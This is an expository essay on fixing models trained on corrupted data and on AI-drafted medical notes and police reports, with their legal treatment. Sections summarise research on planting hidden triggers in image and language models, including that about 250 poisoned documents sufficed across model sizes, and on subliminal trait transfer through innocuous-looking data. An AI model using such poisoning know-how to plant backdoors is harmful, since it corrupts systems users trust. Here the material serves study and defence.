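A reviewer can cross a false entry out of an agent's log and keep using the rest, but deleting one from an AI model's training data does not undo what the model has already learned from it. During training, a program repeatedly shows the model a batch of examples and slightly adjusts its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. Each example affects many parameters that other examples also affect, so no part of the finished model corresponds to a single entry. A developer can train a new model without the entry, but that is expensive and only helps with entries the developer has found.

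### Correcting a model when only some of the bad data is known

Machine unlearning means changing a model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain examples. Most research on it concerns privacy. When people ask a company to delete their data, the company knows which entries to remove, and the ideal result is a model retrained without them.

In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) defined a harder version of machine unlearning, in which someone has manipulated part of the training data and the developer has identified only some of the manipulated entries. For example, if 500 of 50,000 images are manipulated and the developer has found 50, the identified fraction is 10%. Goel and colleagues assume that the identified entries are a random sample of the manipulated ones, as if the developer had carefully inspected a random part of the dataset.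 A good method restores correct answers on the affected inputs without making the model worse at anything else.

The researchers tested existing methods on models that sort small photographs into categories. They altered real photographs and labels instead of generating synthetic ones, but the results depended on whether the bad entries shared a pattern, and synthetic entries can share one too.

In one test, researchers poisoned 1% of the training images by adding a small white mark and giving them all the same label. The model learned to apply that label to any image with the mark. Removing the poisoned images that the developer had found and retraining from scratch did nothing to fix this unless those were more than 80% of the total. At 80%, only 100 poisoned images remained among 49,600, enough to teach the model the same rule again.

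In the other test, Goel and colleagues swapped the labels on half the cat pictures and half the dog pictures. Here retraining helped steadily more as more of the mislabeled pictures were identified.

*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) explains such differences by how much the bad entries have in common. If someone mislabels images at random, each error teaches the model something false about one image, so an error the developer misses does little harm beyond that image. Poisoned images all teach the same false rule, and a model can learn it from a few of them. A developer who finds 80% of the bad entries may therefore remove most of the harm from random mislabeling but none of the harm from poisoning.

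One older method worked against the poison when only 10% of the bad images had been identified. Selective Synaptic Dampening finds parameters that matter far more to the identified images than to the rest of the data, then shrinks them. It took under two minutes, compared with 50 for retraining. But it reduced accuracy on ordinary images by about nine percentage points on the ten-category dataset CIFAR-10, and it did nothing to undo the effect of the swapped cat and dog labels. Goel and colleagues found that the poison depended disproportionately on a few parameters, while the effect of the swapped labels was spread more evenly, so there was no small group to shrink.

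### Newer methods

Schoepf and colleagues' own method, REM, accepts that retraining will bring some of the corruption back and tries to control where it goes:

1. It adds spare capacity to the model.
2. It removes the effect of the identified entries from the original part, which also damages the model's general accuracy.
3. It repairs that damage by training on the full dataset again. All the identified entries pass through one shared path in the spare part, which draws in similar entries that nobody has identified.
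4. It throws the spare part away.

Tests of REM used CIFAR-10 with 1,000 corrupted images and three kinds of corruption, and the share of corrupted images that had been identified ranged from 10% to 100%. On average, the model corrected with REM gave the right label for 81% of the corrupted images, compared with 54% for a retrained model and 35% for an uncorrected one. All three labelled about 90% of clean images correctly.

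*Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) describes CUTS, a method for developers who no longer have the training data. The developer makes new examples of the suspected corruption and briefly trains the model on them, which makes the problem worse. The resulting change in the parameters shows roughly which direction the corruption pushed them. The developer then takes the model as it was before this extra training and moves its parameters the opposite way. CUTS nearly eliminated hidden triggers and recovered much of the accuracy lost to wrong labels. The developer doesn't need a list of bad entries, but has to know what kind of corruption to imitate.

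*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports good results on CIFAR-10 with 100 poisoned images when the developer had identified as few as ten of them. A rival method did better on the 100-category version of the dataset but needed much more computation.

These results are encouraging, but they all come from image classifiers far smaller than a modern chatbot. Newatia and colleagues also tried their method on language models, but they specified exactly which fictional authors the model should forget. The method worked when the model had to forget 1% of the authors. At 5%, the model forgot them but became less useful in general.

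### Where a proportional discount fails

A person deciding whether to use a model often knows, at best, roughly what share of its training data is bad. If they reduce their trust in proportion to that share, a tiny share should cause little concern. That is reasonable for scattered errors and roughly right for a model's overall quality.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on data with different shares of corrupted text and compared each with an otherwise identical model trained on clean data. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text was roughly *C*ε^*a*, where ε is the corrupted share, and *C* and *a* varied with the model's size and the length of its training. The damage shrinks as the share shrinks, but not at the same rate. Cutting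 the share from 4% to 1%, for example, would halve the damage if *a* were 0.5 and reduce it to a sixteenth if *a* were 2. Halder and colleagues prove that *a* would normally be 2 if the training objective responded smoothly to the corruption, but the exponents they measured were not whole numbers.

A model's overall quality is weak evidence of whether it has a hidden trigger, because a model with one behaves normally until the trigger appears. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They put the same number of altered documents in each model's training data to teach it to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. This worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100.

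The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its data, compared with 0.0035% of the smallest model's. The trigger worked about equally well in both, although judging the risk by the documents' share of the data would have made the largest model seem about 20 times safer. Further training on clean text did weaken a similar trigger in another of the study's experiments. The leading models are now much larger than 13 billion parameters, and the study did not test whether the number of documents needed stays constant at that scale.

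Proportional discounting is reasonable when nobody has a reason to trigger the bad behaviour, because hardly anyone will type the phrase by accident and almost all of the model's answers still deserve trust. But the person who planted the documents knows the phrase and can choose when to use it, while a user who doesn't know it cannot tell which inputs to avoid. For this kind of edit, a developer needs an upper limit on the number of entries that teach the same thing, because even a very low limit on their share of the data could leave room for thousands of them.

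### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Poisoned images and documents look wrong to someone who knows what to look for. But in 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can also pick up a trait from machine-made data in which every entry looks harmless, an effect they called subliminal learning.

In their best-known experiment, the researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything but numbers and trained a "student" model on the rest, without the instruction about owls. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the owl.

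The transfer through numbers seemed to require the teacher and student to start as the same model. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, attribute this to accidental connections among a model's parameters, unrelated to the meaning of "owl". Through these connections, an instruction about owls slightly changes which numbers the teacher tends to choose. Training on those numbers can then shift a student with the same connections toward owls, but a different model has different connections.

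They tested this by adding random noise to a model's parameters before using it as both teacher and student. The transfer became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. Noise should have weakened the signal if it depended on meaningful associations, such as cats and their nine lives, so the result supports their explanation, although they acknowledge that it does not prove noise is the only cause.

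Researchers have disagreed about how widely the effect occurs. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that it comes from LoRA, a training method that saves computation by training a small add-on and leaving the model's original parameters unchanged. They found no effect when they trained all the parameters, and the effect often disappeared when they changed the model's standing instructions between training and testing.

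Feng, Springer and colleagues partly corrected this in November in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026). A student model trained on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favored cats named the cat 3% of the time after full training and 87% of the time with the smallest possible add-on. Full training could also pass on the trait, but it needed far more data. They also found weak transfer between different starting models, so a shared starting model makes the effect much stronger but may not be necessary.

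A related effect, phantom transfer, crosses between model families more readily. The teacher answers ordinary questions, and a filter removes every answer that mentions the teacher's bias. Feng and colleagues' results support the view that faint traces of meaning survive the filter.

Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, found such traces by looking at whole datasets. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, subtracted the numbers for an unbiased model's answer to the same question, and averaged the differences. They then found the 20 topics closest to that average. When they could compare the dataset with an unbiased version of the same teacher, at least one of the 20 was related to the true bias 97% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 7%. When they did not know which model was the teacher, the figures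 were 57% and 11%. Every answer in these datasets came from a biased teacher, so a dataset with only a few such answers would probably be harder to diagnose.

The bias in this case is a property of the collection, and a single answer may carry too little of it for anyone to notice. Neville could list the synthetic lines in *Roadrunner*, but even the person who made one of these datasets might be unable to say which entries caused the trait. Some entries seem to matter more than others. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tried to trace the effect to its sources. Dropping as little as 10% of the samples sometimes removed much of the effect, but not consistently. Filtering individual tokens (words or pieces of words) usually worked better, but the best way to choose them required other versions of the teacher with different biases, which a developer who suspects an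 attack is unlikely to have.

Knowing where the data came from is therefore more useful here than reading the entries. A developer who knows which model wrote the data and what instructions it had can judge the risk even if every entry looks harmless.

### A guarantee that needs no location

A developer who expects some bad entries can also limit their effect before training begins. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training data into separate parts, train a model on each part, and let the models vote on every answer. A fixed rule assigns each entry to a part based on the entry's content, so adding one entry does not move any of the others. An inserted entry can therefore affect only one model and change at most one vote.

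Suppose 100 models vote 70 to 30 that a picture shows a cat. In the worst case, each inserted entry switches one vote from "cat" to the other answer, which reduces the lead by two. After 19 insertions the vote is 51 to 49, so up to 19 insertions cannot change the answer, whatever they contain and wherever they are. A twentieth could produce a tie. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), a tie goes to whichever answer comes first in a fixed list, so 20 insertions might or might not change the result.

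Deleting an entry also affects only one model. Altering an entry can affect two, because the new version may belong in a different part from the old one. The same 70–30 vote is therefore safe against any nine alterations. The guarantee also covers hidden triggers, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out, provided they work only because of the poisoned training data.

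The drawback is that each model learns from a small fraction of the data. This matters little for handwritten digits, which are easy to recognise, and Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of their test answers against more than 500 insertions. On CIFAR-10, they could guarantee that share against only nine. The vote there was right about 70% of the time with 50 parts and about 56% of the time with 250. The single models in Goel and colleagues' experiments were right about 90% of the time, though those experiments had a different design.

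*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each entry to train several models. Further improvement may be limited, because under the unproved lethal dose conjecture, no defence can beat these voting methods by more than a constant factor if the models learn as efficiently as possible from their data.

Partition voting also requires an upper limit on the number of bad entries, just as a proportional discount requires one on their share. The winning answer would be safe against 250 insertions only if it led by more than 500 votes, which would take at least 501 models. Training that many language models on separate slices of the data would make each of them much weaker, and it is not obvious how they would vote on an essay. Voting would not help against subliminal learning if the biased teacher had written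 most of the data, because its bias would be in every slice.

### Collections from before generative AI

Some dataset maintainers have decided that they can no longer separate human entries from machine-made ones. The software library wordfreq provides estimates of how often people use words in dozens of languages, based on sources such as Wikipedia, film subtitles, news and the web. In September 2024 its developer, Robyn Speer, announced that the library would get no more updates, so its data stop in 2021. Speer wrote that the web was now full of AI text, and doubted that "anyone has reliable information about post-2021 language usage by humans". Earlier spam in the data, Speer wrote, had been manageable and often easy to recognise. Speer also had other reasons, including the rising cost of data from Twitter and Reddit.

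This amounts to rejecting everything after a certain date, which is easier to defend than rejecting all of *Roadrunner*. A word count is useful only if the person counting knows who used the words, and AI systems overuse some words, such as Speer's example "delve", so much that they distort the totals. Estimating the AI-written share from word frequencies would not have solved the project's problem, because that method needs a benchmark for human usage, which is what wordfreq was meant to provide.

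The older data have become more valuable as a result. Builders of sensitive radiation detectors used to look for steel made before the first nuclear explosions in 1945, because later steel contained traces of fallout. The programmer John Graham-Cumming borrowed the idea for a website that lists collections of text, images and code from before the spread of generative AI. Researchers can use such collections to measure how language has changed, or to train a model to compare with one trained on newer data.

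Outsiders have to be able to check the date, because anyone can put "2019" at the top of a web page written yesterday. If a library copied the whole collection in 2019 and has kept the copy unchanged since, every page in it dates from 2019 or earlier. The copy still contains whatever human errors, spam and machine translation were there in 2019, and it has no examples of newer words or events.

### Test questions in the training data

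Training data can also contain genuine entries that should not be there, such as questions from benchmarks, the tests developers use to compare models. People usually write these questions, and copies often spread across the web and into training data. A model may then answer correctly because it has seen the answer, so its score overstates how well it would do on new questions.

A developer who knows which test questions leaked into the training data can drop them and recalculate the score. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, including all 200 that leaked. It then answered 600 of the other 800 correctly, or 75%. If the developer knows only that at most 200 questions leaked, the developer can't calculate the exact score on the unseen questions, but it is between 75% and 80% as long as the model did at least as well on the leaked questions as on the rest. Without that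 assumption, the Horowitz–Manski bounds run from 75% to 100%.

Developers often advertise differences smaller than five points, though a range that wide may not matter to someone who wants a model that is right most of the time. If a rival scored 78% with no leaked questions, the published scores would not show which model was better. Leakage can distort results on a small part of the test even more. If the model answered 30 of the 50 hardest questions correctly, all 30 could be among the 200 that leaked.

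The best remedy is to write new questions after the model has finished training. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote about a thousand arithmetic problems to match GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about as well on both sets. The researchers did not have to find out which of the old questions had leaked. Once the new questions are published, however, they can end up in the next model's training data.

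## AI-written notes, reports and court evidence

A doctor's note or police report often covers only a few minutes of talk, so a person with the recording can check every sentence, which no one could do for a large model's training data. But AI tools now draft many of these documents, and some of the tools erase the recording or the first draft. A reader may then know that the software sometimes invents passages but be unable to find out whether a particular document contains one.

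### Sentences nobody spoke

OpenAI released Whisper, a program that turns speech into text, in September 2022. It is usually very accurate, but it sometimes adds sentences that nobody spoke. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) was the first large outside test of the problem. It used nearly 40 hours of interviews from a research archive, recorded with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a comparison group who do not. The 437 speakers talked about their lives, retold fairy tales and described pictures. The researchers cut the recordings into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each and ran them through Whisper in April and May 2023.

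Whisper often invented different text each time it transcribed the same recording, which helped the researchers find the inventions. One speaker said, "pick the bread and peanut butter." In April, Whisper followed its version of the sentence with a step about softened butter in a large mixing bowl. In May, it added a step about egg wash instead. The researchers selected segments whose two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than what the speaker had said, then checked them by hand.

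Invented text appeared at least once in 187 segments, or 1.4%. Across both runs, 312 of the 26,280 transcripts contained some, or about 1.2%. Both figures are probably too low, because the method missed any invented text that was the same in both runs.

The researchers judged 38% of the 312 transcripts harmful. Some contained violence or sexual innuendo, some contained made-up names, relationships or illnesses, and some contained a YouTuber's sign-off or a link to a website. In one, a sentence about a boy taking an umbrella led into a passage about killing people.

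Whisper invented text for 1.7% of the segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of the others. The most likely reason for the difference is that Whisper tends to fill pauses with invented text. About 41% of the average recording of a speaker with aphasia contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% for the comparison group. People with aphasia might also find it harder to dispute the invented text.

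By December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, only 12 of the 187 segments still produced invented text. None of the 187 caused comparable errors in speech services from five other companies. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI, but they had chosen those segments because Whisper failed on them, and another company's software might have failed on different ones.

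Newer tests suggest the problem is more general. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a study of whispered speech rather than the Whisper model, tested four other speech models on recordings of noise. Those models wrote text for between 25% and 36% of the files, compared with 4.5% for the study's own model. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that a later version of Whisper, large-v3, wrote text for 40.3% of recordings with no speech. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured a rate of 87% for the same version on their own test recordings, and reduced it to 27% by adjusting the model's internal activity.

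The gap between 40% and 87% shows how much the result depends on the choice of recordings. A consultation or a hearing is mostly speech, so neither figure is an error rate for medical notes or court transcripts. The accuracy of those notes and transcripts also depends on background noise, the length of the pauses and whether the tool cuts out silence first. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that Whisper's faults can spread to other speech models, because developers have trained them on its transcripts.

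### Erasing the consultation

Hospitals were using Whisper despite these faults, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024). The company Nabla built one such tool by adapting Whisper to medical language. More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using the tool, and it had transcribed an estimated seven million visits, according to ABC News' *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*. Nabla's chief technology officer, Martin Raison, said the tool erased the original audio for "data safety reasons."

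A doctor or patient with the recording could listen to any passage they doubted. They could also transcribe the recording again and see which passages changed, as Koenecke and colleagues did, or do so later with a better model. A hospital could check a random sample of its notes against the recordings to estimate how many contained invented text. Nobody can do any of this once the audio is gone. Futurism's *Generative AI and medical documents. What could go wrong?* warned that the paperwork for all seven million visits could contain errors. Most of the notes are probably sound, but nobody can use the audio to show which ones.

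Deleting the recording is especially hard on patients who rely on the transcript because they could not follow the conversation. Slator's *OpenAI's Transcription Tool Whisper Faces Bad Press for Healthcare Hallucinations* mentions deaf patients and people with limited English. If the recording had been kept, they could have asked someone else to listen to it.

Nabla replied that its transcripts did not go directly into the patient's record. A language model first checked the facts in the note against the transcript and the patient's context, and the tool accepted only those with "definitive proof" (TechYes, 2024). This check can catch mistakes made in summarising the transcript, but it is much weaker against mistakes in the transcript itself. If Whisper wrote that a patient took a drug she had never mentioned, the transcript would support the false note, and only something else in her file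 could contradict it.

The company also said that users had never reported hallucination as a significant issue across nine million visits. That is some reassurance about large errors, such as an invented amputation, which doctors would probably notice. Small errors are harder to catch, because a doctor who finishes a note at the end of a long day may not remember whether the patient said she had been dizzy for two days or two weeks, and has no recording to check.

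### Police reports drafted by AI

Draft One is a report-writing tool from Axon, an American company that makes police body cameras. An officer uploads the audio from a camera, and a version of ChatGPT turns it into a narrative. The officer is supposed to correct mistakes and add whatever the audio missed, then export the result as a police report. Supporters say this saves time (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 524*, 2025).

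The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, investigated Axon's Draft One in 2025 and concluded that there was no meaningful way to audit its use. Exporting the report erased the first draft. In EFF's account of the investigation, *Axon's Draft One Is Designed to Defy Transparency*, Guariglia and Maass (2025) found that readers often could not tell which parts of a report came from the AI and which from the officer. If an officer had generated several drafts, nobody could compare them to see whether the software had interpreted the same audio differently. Axon offered an audit log, but EFF found that the examples it obtained revealed little.

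An Axon product manager said in a roundtable discussion that the company discarded the AI-written drafts by design because it did not want to create more disclosure problems for police and prosecutors. This is a poor reason for destroying a draft, since prosecutors have to disclose material because the defence may need it. A better argument is that the draft is not the officer's account, and a defence lawyer might unfairly attribute the software's mistakes to the officer.

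Axon (2025) describes an analysis of the edits officers made to Draft One reports. Police agencies could opt out. The company said it would remove names and addresses from the data it extracted and keep the resulting insights indefinitely. These insights might help Axon improve the product, but a defendant could not use them to find out whether the officer or the software wrote a particular sentence about him.

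California answered both the audit problem and the argument about unfairness in Senate Bill 524, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 October 2025. It took effect in January 2026. Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* describes it as the first law in any American state to require officers to disclose such use. Under the law:

- The report must name the AI program and state that AI wrote all or part of the text.
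- The officer must sign it to confirm that the facts are correct.
- The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, but the draft does not count as the officer's statement.
- An audit trail must identify who used the AI and which footage it drew on, according to AGORA's *California SB 524*.

A reader who has both the first draft and the final report can usually work out which words the officer added or removed. However, an analysis for the California Legislature defines the first draft as the initial document produced solely by AI. If an officer generated three drafts and edited the third, but the agency kept only the first, a reader comparing it with the final report would wrongly attribute some of the software's wording to the officer. An agency can avoid this by keeping every draft.

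EFF reported that prosecutors in King County, Washington, refused all police narratives that officers had produced with AI. Rejecting them all loses little, because officers can write the reports without help. But the policy works only if prosecutors know when an officer has used AI, and not every police department requires officers to disclose it, according to beSpacific's *Cops' favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*.

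### One disputed sentence

In a hypothetical case, police stop a car and find stolen phones in a backpack. An officer's camera records the ten-minute conversation, and the officer uses AI to write the report. One sentence reads, "The driver stated that the backpack was his." The driver denies saying this. The records the police have kept determine what his lawyer can establish in cross-examination.

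| Question | Recording and first draft kept | Neither kept |
|---|---|---|
| Did the driver say the backpack was his? | The court can listen, if the words are audible | The officer's word against the driver's |
| Did the software or the officer write the sentence? | The first draft shows whether it was there before the officer's edits | Only the officer may know |
| Did the officer correct other mistakes? | The lawyer can compare the draft, the report and the recording | The signature shows only that the officer vouched for the result |
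| Does the software make the same mistake again? | An expert can rerun the recording, preferably on the same version | Nobody can test it |
| Did the driver try to hide the backpack? | The sound may not settle this, but video might | The officer's word against the driver's |

Suppose the driver says on the recording, "It's not mine, it's his," and a lorry passes during the first half. If the sentence about the backpack appears word for word in the first draft, the software made the mistake and the officer missed it. That explains the driver's supposed confession and gives the jury a reason to doubt how carefully the officer checked everything else. If the sentence isn't in the draft, the officer probably added it, and the lawyer can pursue a more serious line of questioning.

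If the police had kept only the recording, the court could still find out what the driver said, so the recording matters more for deciding the driver's guilt. The draft matters more for judging the officer's reliability because the court could use it to find out who probably wrote the sentence, though the draft alone would not show whether the sentence was true.

When neither survives, a reader can use an average error rate. Ten minutes of audio contain 60 ten-second segments. If each independently had a 1.2% chance of producing invented text, as Whisper's did in 2023, the chance of at least one invention in the transcript would be about 51%, but the chance for the segment behind the disputed sentence would still be only 1.2%. If misquoted drivers always deny such a sentence, and half of those who really said it deny it too, the driver's denial raises that chance to only about 2.4%.

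A reader who applied a proportional discount would therefore still believe the sentence. But the 1.2% is an average over interviews in which one person mostly spoke at a time. It excludes ordinary mishearings, including attributing one person's words to another, and does not account for lorry noise. With the recording gone, the driver's lawyer cannot show that this passage was noisier than average. I think that is a good reason not to decide the case on the average when the police could have kept the recording.

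Police reports also have much of their effect before a trial. Prosecutors read them when they choose charges and offer plea deals. An officer may reread one to refresh a fading memory, and may then remember the software's mistake as something the driver said. Kate Chatfield, who leads the California Public Defenders Association, said in a press release for the California State Senate that police narratives too often become "the default truth."

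### What courts ask of machine-made evidence

Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party who offers an item to authenticate it by producing enough evidence for a jury to find that the item is what the party says it is. This standard is easy to meet. An officer could probably authenticate an AI-drafted report by testifying that it is the report he signed, but that testimony would not show that the report's contents are true.

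In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), a case about drug-laboratory certificates, the US Supreme Court noted that gaps in the chain of custody normally affect the weight of evidence rather than its admissibility. This approach is sensible when jurors can assess the gap, for example by judging how likely it is that somebody swapped a bag of pills left overnight in an unlocked cupboard. It works less well when a software maker has erased the record of where a sentence came from, because jurors then have almost no basis for judging how far to trust it.

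Under *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), police who lose material that might have helped the defence violate due process only if they acted in bad faith. An officer who exports a Draft One report in the ordinary way is hardly acting in bad faith, so courts have no obvious reason to adopt a conclusive presumption like the one for Dookhan's certificates. A law that requires police to keep the draft, as California's does, gives the defence a much clearer complaint if the draft is missing.

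American judges have spent several years considering Rule 707, a new rule for machine-made evidence. Rule 702 already requires human experts to base their opinions on sufficient facts and apply reliable methods reliably. A party might avoid that test by presenting an AI's conclusion without an expert. The first version of Rule 707, reproduced in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, would have applied the same test to any "machine-generated evidence" that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it.

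Public comments on the proposal were mixed. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" too broad, while others disagreed about whether a party should always need an expert (Furman, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, 2026). In May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule to cover only AI and normally require an expert, but decided not to seek further comment yet. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. By November, officials were moving towards shelving the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

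According to the draft's explanatory note, judges should consider what records an AI system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. Those are the right questions for Nabla's tool or Draft One. But the rule would probably not apply to most of their output, because most of it, such as a statement that a driver claimed a backpack, is not expert opinion. The rule would be more likely to cover an AI's diagnosis.

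The legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin sees a gap in the rules when people without expertise testify about an AI's conclusions. In an article summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), Bellin points out that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. To fill this gap, Bellin looks to hearsay law, which restricts evidence of what someone said outside court. The committee thought hearsay law was a poor fit because its usual remedy is to cross-examine the speaker, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

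The committee has also drafted a rule on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), to hold in reserve. Anyone who claimed that AI had fabricated all or part of an item would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it had. The party offering the item would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. This would prevent lawyers from casting doubt on every video merely because deepfakes exist. But if the rule applied to invented sentences in a transcript, it could put a defendant in the position of the British sub-postmasters, who needed technical records that only their opponents had. If the tool had erased the audio, the defendant would struggle to show that a sentence was invented.

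The committee saw no urgent need for a deepfake rule because few cases have raised the issue. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 surveyed judges had seen evidence challenged as a deepfake. That count excludes any fake that nobody noticed. Ontario is moving sooner, with draft rules for civil cases that cover AI-generated evidence and deepfakes. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reported that the text of the rules was due in November.

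### The exhibits in Mendones

In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing dispute, Ariel and Maridol Mendones represented themselves and asked in March 2025 to win without a trial. Judge Victoria Kolakowski suspected that someone had altered or generated nine of their exhibits. EDRM recounts that at a hearing in June, Maridol Mendones said some of the witnesses in the suspect material were dead or could not be reached.

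Two of the exhibits were videos that supposedly showed a woman named Geri Haas testifying. The judge compared them with a third video of Haas that appeared genuine. eDiscovery Today (2025) quotes the judge's findings that the accent, gestures and expressions were vastly different and that the mouth movements did not match the words. The judge concluded that both exhibits were deepfakes. She also found that a colour image of a man had been pasted into a black-and-white picture from a doorbell camera, and that two sets of messages were AI-generated or at least materially altered.

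The plaintiffs tried to blame Haas for the videos. The judge replied that one video came, according to its metadata, from an iPhone 6 Plus, which could not run Apple's AI features. This argument was weaker than her comparison of the faces and voices, because someone could have made the video with other software, and metadata are easy to change.

The judge remained suspicious of several other exhibits but had no time, money or technical expertise to investigate them. In September 2025 she dismissed the whole case to penalize the plaintiffs for intentionally submitting false evidence. She declined to refer them for prosecution. In November she refused to reconsider the dismissal, according to TechSpot's *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony*.

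Dismissing the case meant the judge did not have to locate every fake. It also excluded the genuine video of Haas, but that was the plaintiffs' own fault. The same penalty would make little sense for a doctor or police officer who, in good faith, signed a record containing an AI's mistake. They may have been careless, but they did not intend to deceive anyone. Dismissing a prosecution could also harm a victim who had no say in how the officer wrote the report.

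### Privacy and deletion

The best argument for erasing recordings is that they contain far more private information than the notes made from them. A patient may cry, mention a relative's drinking, or describe abuse, and the doctor may tactfully leave this out of the notes. If the clinic keeps the recording, hackers can steal it and an opponent in a lawsuit may be able to demand it.

This argument is much weaker for police drafts. A draft normally contains little private information that isn't also in the camera footage or the report, so erasing it protects hardly anyone. It might include a false accusation that the officer removed, but the police can restrict access to the draft without destroying it. California also bars vendors from using the data for most purposes other than the police agency's.

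A recording of a medical consultation could leak, but without it a false note may stay in the patient's file for decades. A clinic could keep the audio for a month and invite the patient to read the note during that time. This would catch some errors while limiting how much a hacker could steal. It would do less for patients who don't read their notes, and for mistakes that matter only years later, when a different doctor relies on them. The clinic could also ask a random sample of patients for permission to keep their recordings longer. It could use these to estimate how often its notes contain errors, but they would not help patients outside the sample find errors in their own notes.

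The clinic could also give the patient the only copy of the recording and keep just its hash, as with an agent's transcript. It would then hold no voice recordings that could leak, and if the patient later disputed the note, it could still check that nobody had edited the recording. But some patients would lose the recording, and a patient whose recording supported the doctor might withhold it.
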